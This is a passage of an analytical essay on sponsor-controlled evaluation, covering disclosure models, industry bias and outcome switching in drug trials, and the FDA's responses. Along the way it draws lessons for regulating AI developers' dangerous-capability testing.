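*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research over time, with the evaluator seeing each result as it arrives. Suppose the evaluator starts out 60% confident that the product is good and will approve it at 90%. The company applies as soon as confidence reaches 90%, because more research could only put the approval at risk. If research is free, the company also continues through bad results until the product is almost certainly bad. Rational confidence doesn't rise or fall on average as evidence comes in, so it reaches 90% two times in three (0.6 divided by 0.9). Even though the company reports every result honestly, that again means 667 approvals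 per 1,000 products, including about 67 bad ones.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control and match them to stages in the history of American drug regulation. Before 1938, companies decided when to stop their research, and doctors and patients could only accept or reject the product. In 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to ask for more evidence, and after 1962 it could commit itself to a standard before the research began. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, both later arrangements lead to full information and no mistakes, while the earliest lets through too many bad products.

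When research is expensive, this ranking can reverse. The evaluator doesn't pay for the research, so it asks for a lot. A company facing a demanding standard gives up sooner when early results are poor, and some of the products it abandons are good. Above a certain cost, total welfare, which includes the company's profits, is higher if the company decides when to stop. The evaluator itself is never worse off for being able to ask for more evidence, and it does at least as well if it can fix a standard in advance as it does deciding case by case. The best standard to fix is a little more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case, since this encourages the company to keep testing. The 99% standard in the table had no downside only because testing was assumed to cost nothing.

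Asking an AI model a few hundred more questions costs far less than running another clinical trial, which favours giving the regulator control. Delay may matter more than the expense, especially if the model would be useful or a competitor is about to release one.

Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome is the same whether the evaluator watches the results come in or the company keeps them private and proves them when it applies, as long as the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell how much the company has left out.

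### Reading silence as bad news

A regulator can respond to missing results by assuming the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples who may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they should expect an empty box. Similarly, a regulator told only that a model scored "below the alarm threshold" should assume it scored just below.

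Suppose ten developers run the same safety test and score 10, 20 and so on up to 100, where 100 is safest. If the regulator assumes that a developer who doesn't publish its score is average, at 55, everyone with 60 or more will publish. The silent ones then average 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. The remaining three average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. The last two average 15, so the one with 20 publishes, and everyone knows that the developer still silent scored 10.

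Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as another case. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If this held for AI developers, a sceptical regulator would not need a law forcing them to publish. But the result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Grossman's buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples, and can check his claims at no cost.

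A regulator often doesn't know whether a developer has run a particular test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this kind of doubt to explain why company managers withhold some information. Investors can't treat a manager's silence as proof of bad news if the manager may have nothing to report.

Suppose again that 60% of models are safe, and that there is an even chance that a developer has run a perfectly accurate test. Developers publish good results and hide bad ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 are silent because they ran no test, and 200 because their model failed. Of these 700 models, 300 are safe, so silence lowers the regulator's confidence that a model is safe only from 60% to 43%. Silence would lower it to 13% if nine in ten developers had run the test, and to 57% if one in ten had. A developer gains from the regulator's doubt about whether it ran a test,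 so it has a reason to keep its testing programme private.

Sometimes the regulator knows that the developer ran a test but not how many times or in how many versions. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A regulator that sees three results and knows there were 20 can discount them in the same way, but it won't if it thinks there were only three. Milgrom left open the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has. Someone reading an AI developer's report is in much the same position. Elicitation raises the same difficulty, since a report that a model failed a task doesn't show how hard anyone tried to make it succeed.

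A developer may also have innocent reasons for silence, such as keeping test questions away from attackers and out of training data, and these weaken the inference from silence. But it could still show the questions to the regulator in confidence, and refusing to do so would be more suspicious. A checklist such as STREAM also helps by making omissions easier to notice, though it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to list.

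Regulators may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which some participants played researchers, who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and others played evaluators, who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

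Even a regulator that draws the right conclusion from a developer's silence may be unable to act on it. Suppose the law allows it to block a model only if it is 90% sure that the model is unsafe. In the example with an even chance of a test, a silent developer's model has a 57% chance of being unsafe, which isn't enough to block it. The developer can therefore hide a bad result and release the model. If the law instead forbids release until the regulator is 90% sure that the model is safe, the regulator must refuse a silent developer, so a developer with a good result has to publish it to get approval. The regulator is equally sceptical in both cases, but hiding a bad result helps the developer only if the reversion point is release.

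## Clinical trials in which the sponsor chooses what to measure

Drug trials provide evidence on whether companies that design their own tests use that control to their advantage, because trials funded by a drug's maker can sometimes be compared with trials of the same drug funded by someone else.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States writes a protocol, a plan that sets out who will take part, what they will take and for how long, and what the researchers will measure. The outcome they use to judge the drug is the *endpoint*. The company, or *sponsor*, then pays for the trial, usually stays closely involved in it, and sends the results to the FDA. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data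 without help from the sponsor or a firm working for it.

### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

The design of a drug trial can bias its result even when the company assigns patients to treatments at random, keeps doctors and patients from knowing who gets which drug, and reports every number correctly. Many of the clearest examples come from trials of antipsychotics, the drugs that treat schizophrenia. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other.

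A sponsor can settle a trial's result before it begins by choosing the endpoint. If a company's drug has little effect on weight, the company can compare it with a drug that makes most patients gain weight, and measure weight. The finding will be true, but the company could have predicted it without a trial.

The company also picks the comparison treatment. Beating a placebo shows that a drug works, but not that it works better than what patients already take. If the company tests against a competing drug, it can choose a weak one. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that sponsors of psychiatric trials tend to choose worse competing drugs.

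Sometimes a company only has to show that its drug is about as good as an older one, and must first decide how much worse the new drug can be and still pass. Heres and colleagues found margins that let a new drug pass with just over 60% of the older drug's effect. If the older drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the new one passes if the data rule out an improvement of less than about 12 points.

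Dose matters because the sponsor chooses it for the competitor's drug as well as its own. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone, which Janssen makes, works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without helping more. Janssen used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, in some cases up to 12. Olanzapine had the opposite trouble: several trials capped it at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. (The earliest trials of risperidone probably began before anyone knew the best dose.)

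Patients have to start risperidone and clozapine at a low dose and build up, whereas they can take a full dose of olanzapine from the first day. A short trial therefore gives olanzapine an advantage, although raising a dose quickly can also cause more side effects.

The choice of patients can make one of two equally good drugs look better. Suppose each drug helps half of the people who have never tried it. A company recruits 200 patients, of whom 80 have already taken the older drug without success, and splits both kinds of patient evenly between the two drugs. In the group taking the new drug, 50 of 100 improve. In the group taking the older one, only 30 of 100 improve, because the 40 who had already tried it don't benefit and half of the other 60 do. Heres and colleagues found that researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded patients like these from such trials.

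Heres and colleagues call most of these biases "subtle" and concede that they can't prove any of them changed a result. Public funding doesn't remove the problem either. The US National Institutes of Health paid for CATIE, a large trial that compared an older antipsychotic with four newer ones, and critics still objected to the doses. According to *CATIE's surprises*, in MDedge, patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 milligrams a day, equivalent to 160 milligrams of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone averaged about 113.

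### How often the sponsor's drug wins

To see whether results were associated with funding, Heres and colleagues had two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses masked. The doctors judged that 27 of the abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. The doctors' scale counted an abstract as favourable even if it called the drugs about equal and gave the sponsor's only a minor advantage, so the 90% figure should be read with some caution.

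Some of the drugs did work better than others, despite the contradictory trials. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than four of its competitors, including risperidone and quetiapine. Olanzapine's maker had been right about that, but a doctor who had only one company's trial couldn't have known it.

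*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies, covering more than 8,000 trials in all. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in 100 industry-funded ones would.

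Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the industry studies were less rigorous. They found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to groups, how many patients they lost track of, or how selectively they reported outcomes. The industry studies did better on *blinding* (hiding who gets which treatment). The flaws that standard bias checks look for therefore can't explain the gap. The gap could come from bias in the choice of question, which those checks mostly don't examine. It could also arise innocently, if companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

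Influential trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because favourable results attract citations. Favourable results were no less common in trials that made the full protocol available (90%) than in those that did not (84%), although only 50 trials were in the second group.

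### Separating design from selective publication

A sponsor's drug could win more often because the company designed its trials to favor the drug, or because it published the trials that went well and did not publish the others. Neither Heres and colleagues nor Lundh and colleagues can distinguish between these explanations, though Oostrom can in part.

Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. In trials where the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine had a financial role, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% of those on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials where the maker had no financial role, 25% responded on the drug and 23% on placebo, a difference of 2 points.

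Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments was 49% larger when its maker was involved in the trial. This result comes mainly from the antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect on their own.

Oostrom then tested whether trial design or selective publication explained the effect. Differences in dose, length, and the number and type of patients accounted for about 4% of it, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −38% to 45%. To test selective publication, Oostrom used 77 unpublished trials to represent trials nobody could find. Counting each of the 77 once reduced the effect by 20%. Only 23% of a set of registered antidepressant trials had results in the data, which suggests that there are about four trials for every visible one. The effect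 falls by half if each of the 77 represents four trials, and by about 90% if every trial in the sample does.

So most of this effect probably comes from hiding trials. But the method deliberately compares only trials with the same comparison drug and main outcome, which are two of the most powerful choices a sponsor has. It therefore can't measure what a company gains by picking a weak competitor or a flattering endpoint. The data also left out some aspects of design, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

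The two explanations also matter differently to doctors and regulators. Doctors mainly see the trials that companies publish, while a company applying to the FDA must also submit its unpublished ones. A regulator that can require this avoids much of the problem of unpublished trials, but it still has to judge designs the company chose.

### Heart rhythm and the CAST trial

Some outcomes patients care about, such as living longer, take years to measure. A *surrogate endpoint* is a quicker measurement used in place of such an outcome. A drug can improve a surrogate without helping the patient, and in the worst known case, patients died as a result.

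Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and cardiologists believed these could set off a fatal rhythm. Several companies developed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Before approving them, the FDA had to decide whether the companies could use suppression as the endpoint or had to count deaths.

Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of that decision. The FDA and the companies organised a conference. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth led the expert panel and set the agenda, with support from several drug companies. Most of the speakers favoured suppressing extra heartbeats, and Morganroth headed off critical discussion when sceptics asked for it. The FDA accepted suppression as a surrogate endpoint, although several of its own people acknowledged that it didn't guarantee that a drug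 would help. Leefmann takes Holman's history as given, so these details rest on one account. This is an indirect form of the agenda setting in the school-budget model, because the companies helped to determine which endpoints the regulator would later consider adequate.

Doctors prescribed the drugs widely. In 1987 researchers with US government support began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test whether the drugs saved lives. They first gave each patient a drug and selected only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had passed the surrogate test. The final report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), covers two of the drugs. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared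 with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Extra beats may well have been a reliable sign of danger in untreated patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but harmed the heart in some other way, which the researchers couldn't identify. Requiring even more suppression would not have helped, because the regulator would have approved whichever drugs acted most strongly on heart rhythm, with no reason to expect fewer deaths.

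### Cancer drugs and survival

Cancer drugs provide the largest body of evidence on surrogates. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For cancer, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink (the response rate) or the time before the disease gets worse.

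*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no improvement in survival for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33, in some cases because the trials had no comparison group. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but for 26 of those it again relied on surrogate endpoints.

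The FDA may be relying on weaker surrogate endpoints over time. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study in which researchers worry that the agency increasingly grants regular approval on surrogates from the start, which removes the duty to run a confirmatory trial. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, also reported that none of 28 conversions from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rates, but seven of 19 did between 2021 and 2023.

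A cancer drug can be worth taking because it eases symptoms, even if it doesn't prolong life. Trials can also miss a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their own treatment fails. FDA staff have defended the pathway, and Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* summarises their 25-year review, which found that more than half of these approvals had gone on to show clinical benefit. But the agency itself judged what counted as benefit, and the later count shows that benefit in this sense need not mean longer life. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better results in ordinary practice for most of the drugs it covered. That work comes largely from Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

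Naci and colleagues estimate that early access also gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life, with three of the 90 approvals accounting for 68% of them. Nearly half of the patients, though, took drugs that turned out not to prolong survival. Requiring survival data before approval would have spared them those drugs, but it would also have delayed the three that provided most of the benefit.

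### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, suggests that others besides companies choose convenient endpoints. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and a demanding endpoint, a score of memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial showed patients on the high dose declining 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

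In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The following June the FDA approved the drug anyway, through the accelerated pathway, because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. The agency had told the panel that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the advisers never voted on the basis for approval. Three of them resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm a benefit, but Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without doing so.

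Here the regulator supplied the surrogate after the company's own endpoint had produced conflicting results. In terms of the earlier model, the FDA may have seen refusal as a bad outcome, because millions of patients were waiting and there had been no new Alzheimer's drug since 2003. A congressional investigation also criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the panel. Amyloid may still prove to be a fair surrogate. Lecanemab, another drug that clears it, slowed decline by 27% in a trial and won regular approval in 2023, though doctors still disagree about whether patients notice a difference that small.

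### What the drug regulator can do about it

The FDA limits the companies' choice of endpoints. Companies usually discuss endpoints with the agency before a large trial, and since 1997 they have been able to request a written agreement on the design. This agreement binds the FDA unless an important scientific problem emerges after the trial begins. The agency can object to an endpoint before the company spends money on the trial, and it can refuse approval afterward.

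The FDA can reject a sponsor's choice of endpoint, as it did with Amarin, which makes a purified fish oil. The agency had agreed that Amarin could seek a wider approval by showing that the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It withdrew the agreement in 2013 because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Amarin already had a trial under way in more than 8,000 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The drug reduced such events by 25%, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. By waiting for a trial with a better endpoint, the agency got much better evidence. Critics then questioned the comparison treatment, arguing that the mineral oil in the placebo capsules might have harmed the patients who took it.

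The FDA also receives data on individual patients and reanalyses them, so a company can't rely on a favourable summary. But access to the data does not always determine the agency's decision. Its statistical reviewer concluded that the evidence for aducanumab did not support approval, and more senior officials approved the drug anyway.

Heres and colleagues also credit sponsors with central randomisation, careful data management, regular audits and detailed knowledge of the drug. The independent trials in their review were often too small to detect much, with 9 to 113 patients per group. Heres and colleagues suggest keeping industry trials and fixing their weak points, for example by asking the competing manufacturer what dose of its own drug to use, or by letting the FDA review the protocol before the trial starts.

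### What carries over to AI

OpenAI uses laboratory troubleshooting questions as a surrogate for how much a model would help someone make a weapon. In CAST, counting deaths showed that the heart-rhythm surrogate was misleading, but no such check is possible for biological weapons. The nearest substitute is to have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model, which is still a surrogate. An error in an AI surrogate may therefore last much longer, and it could overstate or understate the risk. For example, a model might do well on written questions but be little help in a laboratory.

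Choosing a drug's dose in a trial resembles choosing how much time and which tools to give a model in an evaluation, but the incentives differ. A drug company gains by giving its own drug at the best dose, while a developer testing for dangerous abilities may gain by giving its model too little time or too few tools. The incentive in choosing a comparison group is also reversed. A weak comparison makes a drug look more effective, but when a developer reports how much a model adds to what volunteers could do without it, a strong comparison group, perhaps one using an older chatbot, makes the new model look safer.

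The quality of industry drug trials may be the feature least likely to carry over to AI evaluations. A drug company trying to prove that its product works needs a large, careful trial, because noise could hide the benefit. An AI developer usually hopes to find no dangerous effect, so noise works in the developer's favor. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of completing a risky task from 20% to 50%. With ten people in each group, a conventional statistical test would miss the difference more often than not. With 100 in each, it would almost always find it. A regulator could set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the developer to show that the true difference is smaller, as drug regulators do when a company claims its product is no worse than another.

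The FDA's remedies depend on the agency being involved before the trial and seeing everything afterwards. An AI regulator that first learns of a test from a system card can do neither. Tests of AI models are cheap to repeat, however. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, and an outside group can run a published set of questions on a released model for a tiny fraction of that.

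The figures of 27% and 49% both concern whether products work, but a test for dangerous abilities is more like a trial's check for side effects. Lundh and colleagues estimated that industry-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely as others to report favourable results on harms. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be a large bias towards the sponsor, no bias, or a bias the other way.

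## Clinical trials in which the outcome changes after the start

A sponsor that has picked a favourable endpoint can still get a disappointing result. Most trials measure many outcomes, so the people who ran the trial may then be able to report a more favourable one instead. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from those fixed in advance, without disclosing the change.

A trial's plan normally names one or two *primary* outcomes, which are used to judge whether the treatment worked, and a longer list of *secondary* ones. Suppose the primary outcome in an antidepressant trial is the patients' depression score after eight weeks. The drug and placebo groups score the same, but the drug group was less anxious at week four. If the researchers write a paper about anxiety at week four and leave out the depression score, or mention it only as a secondary result, they have switched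 outcomes, even if every number in the paper is correct.

### Ten chances at a significant result

Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If a trial of a useless drug measures one outcome, it therefore has a 5% chance of a false success. If it measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a researcher who can choose the main outcome afterwards can choose one that was significant.

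The 40% includes flukes that favour the placebo. The chance of at least one fluke that favours the drug is about 22%. That chance is lower if the outcomes are related, as two depression scales would be, and if all ten always rose and fell together, choosing among them would gain nothing. But real trials often have more than ten outcomes, and with 27 independent ones the chance is about 50%.

An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, whereas the sponsor of a clinical trial hopes to find an effect. Choosing the main test after seeing the results helps the developer even more than it helps the sponsor. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of showing this. The chance that at least one test misses the danger is 89%, and the developer could then report that test as its main one.

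### Comparing the plan with the paper

Detecting switched outcomes requires the trial's original plan. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) got the plans from two Danish ethics committees, which had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. They found published results for 102 trials, with a median of 27 outcomes each.

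In 51 (62%) of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the plan or the paper, the researchers changed at least one. They demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and left one out in 20. In 11, they presented a primary outcome that the plan didn't mention at all. None of the papers disclosed a change to the plan.

Significant results were also more likely to be reported in full. The odds of complete reporting were 2.4 times as high for a significant measure of benefit as for a non-significant one. If 50% of the non-significant measures were fully reported, for example, 71% of the significant ones would be. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, although the documents showed that all 42 had done so.

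However, the changes to primary outcomes didn't consistently favour significant results. They did in 16 trials, but they favoured non-significant results in 14, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Some researchers may not have known that a primary outcome has to be chosen beforehand, so much of this switching may have been careless. Even so, readers can't tell whether a reported result was for the planned outcome or for one that happened to turn out well.

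*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compares what the FDA was told about a set of trials with what was told to doctors, who mostly read journals. A company that wants approval for a drug must register its trials with the FDA beforehand, state exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, and then report the results of that analysis.

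The FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials (51%) to be positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged 37 of those 51 trials (73%) positive, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the share from 51% to 73%. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 trials that had failed on their primary outcome but whose papers highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of those papers omitted the failed outcome and two played it down. Few of the papers named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues had to use some judgement and treated the first result reported as the main one.

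Unpublished trials and switched outcomes together made the drugs look 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. The trial plans were the same in both cases, but only the FDA held the companies to them.

### COMPare writes to the journals

These trials were fairly old by the time anyone compared them with their plans. In autumn 2015, a team at Oxford tried checking new trials as they were published in five leading medical journals, in a project called COMPare. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Five unpaid medical students did most of the checking.

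CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun if they report the change and explain why. COMPare's *FAQ* likewise counts a declared change as correct reporting. The COMPare team looked for a plan dated before the trial started, or a registry entry if there was none, and searched the trial's paper and its appendices for each planned outcome.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that only nine of 67 trials were free of fault. Across all the trials, researchers reported 58% of the planned outcomes anywhere in their papers. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

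The headline figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count against a trial. Researchers reported primary outcomes more reliably, getting 76% of them right, though 13 of the 67 trials left at least one out. COMPare didn't examine whether the changes favoured the treatment.

The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 faulty trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
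|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that refused every letter had the best record on primary outcomes. The *BMJ* published both of its letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, by which time many doctors would already have read the original paper.

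Goldacre and colleagues published their correspondence with the *New England Journal*. Its editors said that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space to report every secondary outcome. The COMPare team replied that the journal had found space for unplanned outcomes. The editors also said that "any interested reader" could compare the paper with the plan. Readers can do this, but it took COMPare's trained checkers between one and seven hours per trial.

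Journal editors could be wrong about whether a paper reported its planned outcomes. In a trial of a hepatitis C treatment, one planned outcome was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal*'s editors insisted that the paper reported this outcome, but they had confused it with the result from the fourth week of treatment.

*JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were mainly a matter for the people who run it. The editors of *Annals* objected that plans can be mistaken, and that planning ahead is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that plans can be mistaken, but replied that researchers may change a plan as long as they declare the change.

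The *Annals* editors' better argument was that they had reviewed the papers and found nothing that would alter a trial's interpretation. COMPare had no evidence to the contrary. Goldacre and colleagues conceded that not all misreporting would change a trial's overall finding, but argued that tolerating it helps researchers who do want to mislead go unnoticed, because a departure from the plan is no longer a warning sign if nine papers in ten contain one.

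In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the research teams. Some said trials are hard work or that other problems matter more. One team, which had tested treatments for high blood pressure, said it had fixed its analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. This is a serious defence, because researchers can't choose the outcome that makes a drug look best before they know which outcome that is. However, readers can only credit the team for this if the paper explains what changed and when, and the team had registered different outcomes at different times.

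### Whether registration helps

*Pre-registration* means publishing the outcomes a trial will measure and the analysis plan before the results are known. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000, and from 2005 a group of leading medical journals required registration for publication, according to *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

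*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

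Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, about half of them could have looked successful, close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. Success is harder to show when a new treatment is compared with an established drug, but the later trials were no more likely to make that comparison. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25, which if anything should have produced more positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. They accept that either change could have contributed and don't claim that registration caused the fall.

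The choice of endpoint may also explain some of the fall in successes, but it can't explain most of it. By a rough count of the listed trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones had a surrogate such as blood pressure or artery width as their primary outcome, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are often easier to improve than survival. But among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, successes still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21.

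A bigger difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Their researchers registered them before publishing, but registration can't have shaped how the trials began, and at most it limited what the researchers could report at the end.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. It suggests, as one explanation, that sponsors registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

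Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as before. Registration may explain some of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a 2007 law had begun to require companies to publish results.

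Registration probably helps, though nobody has measured well by how much, and it hasn't stopped researchers from switching outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covered 559 published trials. About 30% had no usable plan, because the researchers had never registered the trial, had registered it after it finished or had not clearly described a primary outcome. Of the 389 with a proper registry entry, 33% had changed a primary outcome by publication.

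### Edits to the registry itself

Researchers can also change the plan in the registry. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions, but readers have to look for them. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full registry history of 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. In 23% of them, the primary outcome changed after the trial began. Most of the changes were minor, such as added detail, but 8% of the trials had a major one, in which a primary outcome was added, dropped or exchanged with a secondary one. In 36 trials, a major change came after the results were published.

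For a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues also compared the registry with the published paper. In 14% of them, the paper matched the latest registry entry but that entry differed from an earlier one, so a reviewer who checked only the current version would have found no discrepancy. Across all kinds of change, a primary outcome changed in 161 of the 292 trials, and two of the published papers disclosed the change.

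Disclosure is better in some fields. *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes* found that 19% of 755 large cancer trials changed the primary endpoint after the start, and that about 30% of those reported the change in a published article. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changes in 19 of 87 registry entries for early COVID-19 trials, and the trial researchers justified eight of the 19 in print.

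*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, extends the evidence to studies that follow patients who happened to get different treatments, rather than assigning treatments at random. It covers 124 studies registered within a month of starting. Sixty (48%) switched a primary outcome, and two of these explained why. The direction of the changes was much clearer than in the Danish trials. In 57 studies the researchers made a change other than just omitting an outcome, and in 44 of those (77%) the change favoured a significant result.

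Only 30 of the 124 studies had fully specified their primary outcome at the start, stating what they would measure, when, and how they would summarise it. A plan to measure "depression" doesn't specify the scale or the week, so the researchers can choose them later without technically departing from the plan. AI safety frameworks that set a threshold at "severe" harm have the same weakness.

### Companies and academics

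Commercial sponsorship appears to explain a modest share of these changes at most. In the Danish trials, the primary outcome changed in 31 of the 56 funded entirely by companies (55%) and in 20 of the other 46 (43%). If company funding caused that whole gap, it would account for about seven of the 51 changes, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from none to about 17. Some of the other 46 trials were also partly funded by industry, which may hide some of the difference. Chan and colleagues found no link between funding and the tendency to report significant results more fully.

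Holst and colleagues found that companies had edited the primary outcome in the registry in 47% of their trials, and other sponsors in 14%. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often the paper departed from the latest entry. Perhaps companies, which have staff for this kind of paperwork, are more diligent about updating the registry when a plan changes, in which case some of their edits reflect better record-keeping. The *BMJ* study found no study characteristic significantly associated with switching, and COMPare broke its results down by journal, not by funder.

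All this fits the finding of Lundh and colleagues that industry studies report outcomes no more selectively than others. Academics don't profit from a drug's sales, but a positive result can help them publish and win grants. Handing AI evaluations to university researchers would therefore remove the profit motive for choosing outcomes after seeing the results, but the career motive would remain, especially if a startling finding about a famous model is easier to publish than a dull one.

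### Who does the checking

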